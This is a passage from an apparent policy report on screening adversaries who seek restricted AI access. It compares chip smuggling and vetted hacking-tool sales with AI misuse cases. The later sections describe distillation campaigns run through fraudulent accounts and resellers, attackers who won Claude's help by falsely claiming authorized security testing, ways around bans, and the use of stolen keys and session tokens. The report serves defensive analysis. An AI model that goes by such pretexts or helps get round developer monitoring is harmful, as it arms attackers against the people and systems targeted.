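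The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, is weaker because no one has charged it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the site. The American criminal investigation is still open. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired an American law firm to lead a count of its chips.

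Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). A firm may make misleading statements about who runs it to hide a barred customer or for some other reason. After more than two years, two governments with powers of search and interview have not publicly settled which explanation applies to Megaspeed. An AI company reviewing an application in two days or two weeks is unlikely to do better with similar evidence.

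### How many chips get through

The best-known estimate comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence.

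Later allegations make the bottom of that range look too low. Prosecutors say that $510 million in servers went from Supermicro to China within a few weeks. A server with eight advanced chips costs roughly $300,000 to $400,000, so that shipment would contain between 10,000 and 14,000 chips. That is about as many as the low estimate for all smuggling in a year. The comparison is loose, since the shipments took place in 2025 and the estimate is for 2024.

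There is other evidence of a large trade. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months, or 20,000 to 27,000 chips at the same prices. An indictment in Taiwan alleges that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips, a more recent model, entered China. In California, prosecutors have charged the owner of another technology company with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

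Sales records alone are a poor guide to smuggling, because companies often pay through an office in one country for machines that they install in another. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, more than any country except the United States, which led some to suspect that the chips were going on to China. But most of these chips never passed through Singapore. According to its government, goods physically delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

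### What caught cases leave out

Court cases can't show what share of front companies pass a seller's checks. Suppose 100 front companies approach one seller, which admits 10, while only 10 approach another, which admits them all. If investigators later catch half of the companies each seller admitted, both sellers end up with five court cases, even though their pass rates are 10% and 100%. Calculating those rates requires knowing how many front companies applied to each seller and how many it turned away.

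Nobody normally records those refusals as successes. A supplier that becomes suspicious of an order may just stop answering, and the buyer can try another supplier. GAO had sent a forged license to a foreign vendor itself, which is the only reason it learned that the vendor had caught the forgery. Court records therefore overrepresent the checks that failed.

Prosecuted schemes may also differ from those still running. Large schemes attract attention, and people who exchange incriminating messages or relabel goods in American warehouses are easier to convict, so court cases could make smugglers look more careless than the successful ones are. Prosecutors may instead focus on the most sophisticated networks and ignore small sellers who carry a few chips in a suitcase, which would make smugglers look more sophisticated than most are. It is unclear from the cases which bias is larger.

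The court records show that some kinds of adversary exist. If the Supermicro allegations are true, a buyer was willing to pay for thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors, and anyone designing a check for a well-resourced adversary has to allow for that. Like GAO's tests, though, the records can't establish adverse selection, because they don't show how many honest buyers the same checks delayed or refused.

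### Looking for missing trade with Russia

Trade statistics can reveal diversion that never leads to a court case. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned exports to Russia of many goods with military uses. Economists then examined trade figures for Russia's neighbors to see whether the banned goods were being diverted through them.

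The basic method for estimating rerouted trade compares imports of banned goods with imports of goods that remained legal. Suppose that after the war began, a country near Russia increased its imports of banned goods from Europe from $10 million to $50 million, and its imports of other European goods from $100 million to $150 million. The other imports grew by half, perhaps because the economy was growing or because companies had moved there from Russia. If imports of banned goods had also grown by half, they would have reached $15 million, so the estimate of rerouted trade is the remaining $35 million.

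Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) used a comparison of this kind in *The Eurasian Roundabout*, a paper for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. They found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply after the invasion of Ukraine, and that exports of sanctioned goods rose more, which is consistent with goods being rerouted to Russia. However, the additional trade was small compared with the fall in direct exports to Russia.

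Russian customs records allow a more direct measurement, because they list what arrived, including goods that came through countries outside the sanctions. Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, used them to track the electronics and other parts that Russia needs for weapons. In the first ten months of 2023, imports of the goods that matter most on the battlefield were only about 10% below their pre-sanctions level, and imports of a wider group of critical components were about 29% below. These figures measure value, so if prices rose, the quantity fell further. For example, if prices rose 30%, a 10% fall in value would mean a fall of about 31% in quantity.

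Intermediaries in China and Hong Kong handled much of this trade. In 2023, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei examined large chip shipments in Russian customs records and found that about three quarters of those labeled as American products had come from Hong Kong or mainland China. Many of the exporters were small companies, and some had formed after the invasion.

Company registers show such new firms appearing, but they can mislead when used alone. The Turkish chambers of commerce counted 1,363 new companies with Russian shareholders in 2022, up from 177 in 2021. Some may have been set up to evade sanctions. But many Russians left Russia that year because they opposed the war or feared conscription, and some needed a company to earn a living. A screener that treated every new Russian-owned firm in Turkey as a front would have shut out many people who had left because of the war.

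Company registrations and customs records are more informative together. A company that forms in April and starts shipping American processors to Russia soon afterward is much more suspicious than one that merely forms in April. But the records rarely show intent, because the customs entry is the same whether the exporter knew where its goods would end up, preferred not to ask, or sold them to a customer who lied.

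### The case for imperfect controls

Controls that smugglers regularly evade can still be worth having if they make the goods more expensive, slower to arrive and scarcer, and there is decent evidence that they do. The Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies found in 2025 that prices of export-controlled goods sold from China to Russia had risen by 87% since 2021, against 9% for similar goods sold to other countries. Russian buyers were paying about 72% more than if their prices had risen at the same rate as everyone else's, and could buy about 42% less on a fixed budget.

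The Financial Times reported in 2025 that smuggled AI servers sold in China for about 50% more than similar ones in the United States, so a fixed budget would buy a third fewer servers. The Florida allegations also suggest delay. According to the indictment, the conspiracy began in September 2023, but its first completed exports, of A100 chips that Nvidia had introduced in 2020, took place between October 2024 and January 2025. Some of that delay may have had nothing to do with the export controls.

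The premium also helps fund evasion, though, because it goes to the smugglers. If they can sell $100 million of servers for $150 million, they can spend heavily on premises, lawyers and dummy equipment and still make a profit. In terms of the separation condition, the control raises both the adversary's cost of passing and the gain from passing. It still deters an opportunist who can't raise the initial $100 million.

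Stricter rules also burden honest buyers. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exporting advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand would require a license because of the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule exempts qualifying buyers that are based in the United States or have a parent company based there, as long as the exporter reports the sale. Exports to an honest Malaysian data center therefore now require a license that exports to a nearby American competitor may not.

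The exemption makes administrative sense because American authorities can more easily question or prosecute a domestic company. But an American address is weak evidence of honesty. Janford Realtor was in Florida, Hao Global was in Texas, and the company in the $300 million case, Earthmade Computer, is in California, according to Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026). Location can serve as one of Spence's indices only while adversaries can't acquire it, and anyone with an associate in the United States can acquire an American address.

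### Why access to a model is different

The same rule also requires data centers abroad to get a license for advanced chips if they will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicted that this would hurt Chinese companies that train their models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. These companies had been able to rent the chips there without smuggling them.

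Access to an AI model is further still from a physical good. The table compares it with chips.

| | AI chips | Access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| **What an approved buyer passes on** | Hardware that someone has to ship | A login, or the model's answers |
| **Who can check along the way** | Shippers, customs officers, inspectors | Mainly the developer |
| **What the supplier knows after the sale** | Little, unless it inspects | Prompts and answers, unless it has agreed not to keep them |
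| **What happens after discovery** | The recipient usually keeps working chips | The developer can end access at once, but the user keeps anything already produced |
| **Amount needed to do serious harm** | Often thousands of chips | Possibly one finished exploit |

The argument that imperfect controls help by reducing quantity applies only partly to identity verification. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, so a country that gets a third fewer is worse off. But an intelligence service trying to break into one particular network may need only one approved account for a week. Making that account 50% more expensive would change little, and so would delaying it by a month, unless defenders used the month to fix the flaw the service planned to exploit.

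Passing on access is also easier than moving servers. A member of an access program can run a query for somebody else and send back the answer, as resellers do, with no warehouse, labels or customs declaration. So a developer has fewer chances to discover diversion by accident, for example through a detained shipment or a freight agent's remark.

However, a developer that monitors its members can see far more after approval than a chip supplier can. Dell and Asus could not tell what a server in Malaysia was computing. In the Singapore case, the alleged false statements to suppliers continued for about 15 months. A developer could detect a front company in its first session if it asked a model to attack systems the company had no authority to test, but might not detect one that passed off stolen source code as its own.

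## Vetted access to hacking tools and vulnerability data

Some companies have long sold hacking tools or disclosed details of newly found flaws only to security professionals they have vetted. These arrangements are the closest precedents for AI access programs because the applicants make the same claims about themselves and the products are as useful for attack as for defense.

These tools imitate an intruder who already has access to a network. They help the operator move from one machine to the next without being detected. Red teams use them to test whether an organization would notice a real break-in.

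### Brute Ratel's license check

Chetan Nayak, a former red-team member at two large security firms, released the hacking tool Brute Ratel in December 2020. Its main attraction was that it could evade the software that companies use to detect intruders. By May 2022 Nayak had about 350 customers, who paid $2,500 per user per year, according to *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal* by the security research team Unit 42. The team had found the tool hidden in a file that looked like a job applicant's CV. None of the 56 antivirus products that scanned the file that month flagged it. The packaging resembled the methods of a Russian state-backed group, though Unit 42 couldn't attribute the file with certainty.

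According to SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers*, Nayak said the attackers had used a license leaked by a customer's disgruntled employee. Vitali Kremez, head of the security firm AdvIntel, said former members of the ransomware gang Conti were also creating fake US companies to pass Nayak's license verification.

The verification was light. Buyers had to provide and verify a business email address before receiving a license, according to IT World Canada. A shell company costs at most a few thousand dollars, so a false identity might have cost about as much as the license itself. The case is weaker evidence about checks that look into a company's owners and clients. The claim also depends on Kremez's word, since SC Media and IT World Canada both took it from the same news article, and neither names the companies or gives their number. Even ten false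 companies would have been less than 3% of the 350 customers.

In September 2022 someone uploaded a complete copy of Brute Ratel to VirusTotal, a site that tests files for malware and lets researchers download them. Nayak accused MDSec, a competitor, but BushidoToken (2022) says in *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* that the accusation was disproven and that nobody knows who uploaded the file. A Russian-speaking group then removed the license check, and copies spread through criminal forums. Until then, Nayak could revoke a license when he discovered that a customer was a criminal. Thomas explains in *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground* that the cracked version needed no license.

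Even so, few criminals seem to have used Brute Ratel. For *The Phantom Menace*, Gallagher searched detection data from the security company Sophos covering September 2022 to March 2023. Leaving out tests, he found fewer than 20 detections of Brute Ratel, compared with thousands of an older tool, Cobalt Strike. The attackers who did use Brute Ratel had ample resources and specific targets. Gallagher suggests that Nayak's later controls may have limited newer versions to attackers who could hide a purchase behind a front company. If so, the check kept out most attackers but not the most capable ones.

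Other explanations fit the data too. Criminals complained about the interface, and the leaked copy let security companies study the tool and detect it. Anyone could get the cracked version during most of this period, so the license check can't be the main reason ordinary criminals ignored the tool. Sophos also couldn't count intrusions that its products missed, and Brute Ratel was designed to evade detection. Gallagher found a recent version for sale on criminal marketplaces at $4,000, $1,000 above the official price. If the offer was genuine, the license check raised the price for a barred buyer by only a third.

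### Cobalt Strike's unlicensed copies

Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, vets customers more thoroughly. It examines every order and trial request for signs of deception and considers whether the buyer has a plausible use for the tool. It checks foreign buyers against US government lists of prohibited parties. It also weakens the trial version, and the licensed product adds a customer identifier to the files it generates.

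These controls couldn't stop people who never applied. In November 2020 somebody posted the source code of Cobalt Strike 4.0 online, and ransomware gangs and state-backed hackers adopted it widely. According to Microsoft, hackers used cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years. In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system.

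Police and companies had to deal with these copies after the fact. In July 2024, an international operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses linked to unlicensed copies, and service providers have taken down 593 of them, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) attributes the 80% drop to a wider effort with Microsoft and a health-sector group. A leaked tool can be made harder to use, but this took years of work that vetting was meant to make unnecessary.

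A valid license was still worth something to criminals. In February 2022, a Ukrainian researcher leaked almost two years of Conti's internal chats. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) found that the gang had spent months and $60,000 in 2021 acquiring a valid Cobalt Strike license. About half the money apparently paid for the license, and the rest went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for Conti. It is unclear from the chats why the gang didn't use a free copy, but one likely reason is that security products could detect the leaked version.

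The vetting therefore seems to have delayed Conti and doubled the price it paid. But Conti took in at least $180 million that year, and $60,000 is about 0.03% of that.

### Asking what the tool is for

Questions about purpose can catch an applicant whose identity looks genuine. Strategic Cyber, which made Cobalt Strike before Fortra took over, received a trial request apparently from a detective at a small-town police department. The email address belonged to the department, and the applicant's identity and location raised no concerns. But the company couldn't see why a small police department would need to simulate an advanced attack, so it refused. It then received a strangely worded follow-up from the same address under the name "Minolta Copier". Strategic Cyber concluded that someone had hacked the department, and it phoned the department to warn it.

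The question worked because the purpose didn't fit the organization. It would have been less useful against an intruder using a real security firm's email account.

MDSec, which sells a similar tool called Nighthawk, expects barred buyers to try to get it through shell companies and resellers. According to MDSec's *Nighthawk*, the firm asks each company that wants to buy the tool for its beneficial owner, the location of the users and documents about the intended use. Most prospective buyers also attend a two-hour online demonstration, which lets MDSec meet them. MDSec had seen no abuse of the tool when it described these measures.

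MDSec also requires customers to buy at least three licenses, which shuts out individuals, contractors and the smallest teams. People publicly criticized this rule, but MDSec says it made vetting much easier because mostly serious, established red teams now apply. But a minimum purchase doesn't test honesty, and Conti could have paid for three licenses more easily than a freelance tester could.

### Microsoft's early warnings

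Attackers can study Microsoft's monthly security updates to learn what flaws the old code had, which puts customers who haven't installed the updates at risk. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft describes the flaws to makers of security products shortly before each release, so that those products can block attacks from the first day.

Microsoft says the current entry rules require members to sell security products that actively protect its customers and to build their own protections from the information they receive. Companies that make attack tools can't join. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and must report after each release, including on which flaws their products now cover. These rules are a demanding test of whether a company does the work it claims. A front company with only a website would fail, and one that built a working product would have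 to keep reporting results.

The proven leak came from a real security company. In March 2012, code that exploited a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature appeared in public two days after Microsoft released a fix. The code could crash a computer but not take control of it. Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) noted that details of the code seemed to match what MAPP members had received. In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that the company had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*, DPTech had leaked sample attack code that Microsoft shared with it.

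Later cases are less certain. TecnetOne's *Microsoft Tightens Security After SharePoint Attacks Linked to China* mentions a suspicion that attackers obtained MAPP information before the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers. In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. They compromised dozens of government agencies and companies, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). Microsoft investigated whether a leak from MAPP had helped them, but *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) describes the connection only as something people believed.

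Microsoft changed the rules that month anyway. The new limits apply to members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, a spokesperson told Bloomberg (Bloomberg Tax, *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). These members now receive general information six hours before an update and no sample attack code. Members without such a duty get 24 hours' notice, or five days if they have a strong record. Previously, members typically received details two weeks ahead, according to a Register report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*.

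Under the rule, Microsoft doesn't have to judge whether a particular Chinese member is honest, which matters because the law can compel even an honest company to hand over what it knows. The rule makes access less valuable to an adversary, since a leak six hours before the update helps attackers much less than a leak two weeks before. But it also gives honest Chinese security companies less time to protect their customers.

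### A criminal group's testing firms

FIN7, a criminal group that has stolen more than 20 million payment card records, created fake security companies to recruit staff. The first, Combi Security, hired penetration testers to break into retailers' networks, where FIN7 installed software that collected card details, according to The Record's *Cybercrime gang sets up fake company to hire security experts*. After the US Justice Department exposed Combi in 2018, FIN7 set up another, Bastion Secure, to recruit people for ransomware attacks.

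Gemini Advisory discovered the second company, Bastion Secure, through one of its sources. *FIN7 Recruits Talent for Push into Ransomware* (2021) describes how the company offered the source a job and sent files that analysts recognized as FIN7's hacking tools. The Hacker News' *Hackers Set Up Fake Company to Get IT Experts to Launch Ransomware* (2021) explains that FIN7 had filled the company's public profile with true information about real security firms, so a web search seemed to confirm that the company was legitimate. FIN7 was active again in 2024, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *The Stark Truth Behind the Resurgence of Russia's Fin7* (2024).

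These accounts don't report that FIN7 used either company to obtain restricted tools. But a reviewer who checked the employees' certificates or interviewed them might have found nothing suspicious, because recruits could be skilled, honest people who believed they were doing authorized tests. The organizations the companies "tested" had never hired them. Anthropic's requirement that small testing firms show a contract, report or client reference could help reviewers detect this, provided someone contacts the client.

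### Professionals who changed sides

Peter Williams would have been a convincing applicant to almost any access program. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and became general manager of Trenchant, which sells hacking tools only to the US government and its allies. Over three years he stole eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Williams admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million.

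Trenchant kept the code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams had legitimate access and copied it to a portable drive. Zetter recounts in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* that when the company learned of a leak in October 2024, it put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry. In June 2025 he agreed to another sale, for $500,000, and days later he met with the FBI about the theft. Williams had also removed anything in the files that pointed to him or his employer. Fortra and MDSec rely on hidden identifiers to trace misuse, and a skilled insider may be able to remove those too.

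Three Americans who worked in cybersecurity began committing ransomware crimes in 2023. One of them, Angelo Martino, negotiated with extortionists on behalf of their victims. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, he took money from the BlackCat ransomware group to secretly tell it how much five of those victims were prepared to pay. He also attacked other companies with Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, and one victim paid them about $1.2 million. Goldberg and Martin were each sentenced to four years in prison in spring 2026, and Martino to 70 months that July.

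Martino misused information he got through his job. In the joint attacks, the men used ransomware that BlackCat supplied in exchange for 20% of the proceeds, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. These attacks therefore didn't depend on vetted access, but each of the men could have shown an access program a genuine ID and a genuine job in security.

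### Four kinds of failure

The table sorts the cases by what went wrong. The categories overlap, because an employee who leaks a tool on purpose fits under both insiders and leakage.

| Failure | Examples | What an identity check can do |
|---|---|---|
| **False identity:** the applicant isn't who it claims to be | Former Conti members' fake US companies; the hacked police account | Catch some cases, if it goes beyond registration papers and email addresses |
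| **True identity, hidden loyalty:** a real applicant secretly acts for someone else | The company that bought Cobalt Strike for Conti | Very little, because the documents are genuine |
| **Insider misuse:** someone inside a trusted organization abuses their position | Williams; Martino; the employee who leaked a Brute Ratel license | Exclude people with a known record, and help trace a culprit |
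| **Leakage after approval:** the tool or information escapes from those entitled to hold it | DPTech; the Cobalt Strike source code; the Brute Ratel upload | Nothing to stop people who use the leaked material |

An identity check directly addresses only the first of these. It also has some value against people who misbehave under their real identity, because it gives the police a name. This may deter someone like Williams, who lost his house and his freedom. It is less likely to deter a foreign gang member whom the police can't reach, although the company that bought the license for Conti had more to lose.

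Nayak had to give customers a copy of his program, and he couldn't revoke it once somebody had cracked it. An AI developer that keeps its model on its own servers doesn't have this problem unless someone steals the model, but an exploit written with the model can still spread as the cracked tools did.

### Benefits nobody has measured

The programs do help defenders. MAPP members can protect computers whose owners haven't yet installed an update, and Microsoft requires members to report data on how those protections perform. Microsoft should be able to use this data to estimate how many attacks the early warnings stop, but its public description of the program gives no total. Microsoft kept MAPP running for 13 years after the DPTech leak, which suggests that it considers the program worth the risk, though it also benefits when other companies protect its products.

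It is harder to judge what Brute Ratel and Cobalt Strike offer beyond open-source tools, which do similar work and are free for anyone to download. In Gallagher's data, attackers used one of these free tools, Meterpreter, far more often than Brute Ratel. Refusing to sell Brute Ratel to a criminal may therefore have prevented little harm. Vetting can prevent more harm when the restricted product does things that no free one can, as AI companies say theirs do.

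None of these companies appears to have published how many adversaries it has refused or admitted. In a 2021 response to a human rights organization, Cobalt Strike's maker conceded that the tool would "occasionally be misappropriated", but gave no figure (Cobalt Strike, 2021). MDSec came closest to giving a count of refusals when it said it had rejected many more approaches than it accepted. It attributed this to the buyers' countries, because it sold only where its existing British export licenses allowed. Those licenses covered the European Union, the United States and a few other rich countries, so MDSec would have refused an honest red team at a Brazilian bank. Outflank, another seller of red-team tools, excludes users in 20 countries, including Russia and Ukraine.

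## Adversaries found using AI services

AI companies reveal more about the adversaries they find than sellers of hacking tools do. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US security agencies described the use of AI models by spies, criminals and companies barred from access, often giving the number of accounts involved. Most of these users had ordinary accounts, which require far less verification than access programs do. The cases therefore can't measure how often adversaries pass the stricter checks, but they are good evidence of how much effort adversaries will put into getting access and how developers notice them.

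### Copying a model through its answers

The largest operations were attempts to copy the models through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate its answers. Answers that spell out the reasoning are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. A developer with enough accounts can also distill a competitor's model without breaking into its systems.

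Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation attacks on Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but the laboratories had made more than 16 million exchanges with it, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

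The laboratories gained access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, the network replaced it with another.

Anthropic also said that the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts were those for education, security research programs and startups. Many students, independent researchers and young companies are constrained legitimate users, so this fits the worry that a route designed for them will also attract adversaries. Anthropic tightened verification on all three routes, so honest students and founders face stricter checks because of the resellers' fraud. It didn't describe the earlier checks or give a count for each route, so the episode shows which routes adversaries preferred but not whether a careful check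 would have stopped them.

### Tracing the accounts

Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated bursts, and request metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers. Data from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

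None of these clues came from an application form, and few would have stood out in a single account. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which an honest customer might also ask. Anthropic recognized the pattern when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

In a later case, according to Euronext, Anthropic told two US senators in a June 10 letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. The campaign was more conspicuous at its peak. Anthropic later counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, or roughly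 one every 100 seconds around the clock.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advised developers to watch for similar signs. The agencies recommended comparing each account's usage with its subscription, looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and sharing data with cloud companies and other developers. They accused six Chinese companies of running these campaigns, including the three from February, and thought the Chinese government probably knew. The advisory is unreliable on some details. For example, it dates DeepSeek's copying of GPT-5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

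### What the accused companies replied

None of the three laboratories had publicly answered the February accusation when TechInformed reported it. In June, Alibaba didn't respond to the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress. His comments defend the technique, which Anthropic also considers legitimate, but don't address the fake accounts.

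Western reactions were skeptical for another reason. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement bears more on how much sympathy the company deserves than on whether it counted the accounts correctly. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation and holds most of the evidence, but the agencies' advisory broadly supports it, and OpenAI has reported something similar. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, which began by early July 2026, to extract the normally hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators manipulated their conversations with the models rather than breaking into a database.

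US export controls don't cover large-scale copying of this kind (Osmonbekov, 2026), so the law helps less here than it does with smuggled chips.

### After the bans

The copying continued after the February bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, including all three from February. It gives counts for five of the seven.

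| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

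DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Either the copying grew that much or Anthropic got better at recognizing it. Bans also seem to have been easy to get around. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first group of accounts, the operators quickly moved to the second, and some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

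MiniMax went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company that had no obvious connection to it. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect its customers' exchanges as training data. Of these cases, this one most resembles the front companies that bought chips. Company documents would have identified the shell rather than MiniMax, and a check on whether the shell did real business would have found real customers.

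Other laboratories got their data without appearing as applicants. SenseTime bought conversation records from vendors who had collected them from users of other services. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's, so those customers didn't know they were using Claude. Even a perfect identity check on them would have revealed nothing about the company collecting the answers.

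Anthropic now requires some users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from a barred country, and it bans those who fail. It makes these checks after seeing how someone uses the service, whereas an access program checks identity before allowing use.

### People who claimed to be doing honest work

In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had used Claude to carry out largely autonomous attacks. The group had told Claude the work was legitimate security testing. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

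The group only had to convince the model, and typing a false claim takes almost no effort. The November case therefore supports requiring evidence, as access programs do, but it gives little indication of how reliable that evidence would be.

Some attackers could supply part of the evidence that verification might require. Anthropic traced one espionage operation, which targeted about 50 organizations, to Chinese-speaking operators probably based in Changsha. Two were computing undergraduates, and one member of the group had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. A self-taught researcher would offer a record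 of reported flaws in place of a certificate. Such a record is good evidence of skill, but this person was apparently earning bounties while committing extortion.

Location checks were even weaker. Operators linked to Iranian state propaganda bodies hid their location and registered with foreign phone numbers. They later named their institutions and job titles in conversations with Claude, which exposed them.

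The biology cases are the hardest to judge. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The request came through a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists, some at military institutes, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform routed traffic through a service that kept no record of the content. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator returned within days.

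Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and doesn't claim that they meant harm. Their qualifications and positions were real, so a credential check would probably have confirmed what they said about themselves. Screening by nationality or institution would have excluded them, but it would also exclude many harmless people. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

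Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biology capabilities only through programs for trusted users, and only if it retains some data. The evidence is stronger for retaining data than for vetting users, because the reseller had relied on a service that stored nothing. An approved laboratory exempt from data retention could leave a similar gap in the records.

### Stolen accounts

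An identity check connects an account to a person on the day of the check. Someone who later steals the account gets its verified status without having applied for it.

Thieves often take API keys, which are strings of characters that let software use a paid service. Anthropic describes a French-speaking political hacker who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners, so the attacks appeared to come from legitimate customers. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic's access program requires organizations to replace their keys weekly, which would have limited that use to a week unless the thieves had also stolen the new key.

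A stronger login doesn't always keep criminals out of other people's accounts. After a user logs in, the service gives the browser a session token as proof, and The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) warns that criminals can reuse stolen tokens without logging in. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026), citing security researchers at FortiGuard Labs, describes hackers who used a leaked administrator key for an Amazon cloud account to subscribe to AI models at the owner's expense. A reviewer investigating that customer would have found the account's real owner, much as Strategic Cyber found a real police department behind its suspicious trial request.

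Criminals can also exploit identity checks completed by real people. One Russian-speaking group tricked people into completing genuine identity checks for other online services, then took over the verified sessions. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone has used this method against an AI access program, but requiring a photo ID and a selfie would not stop it, because the documents and the person presenting them are authentic.

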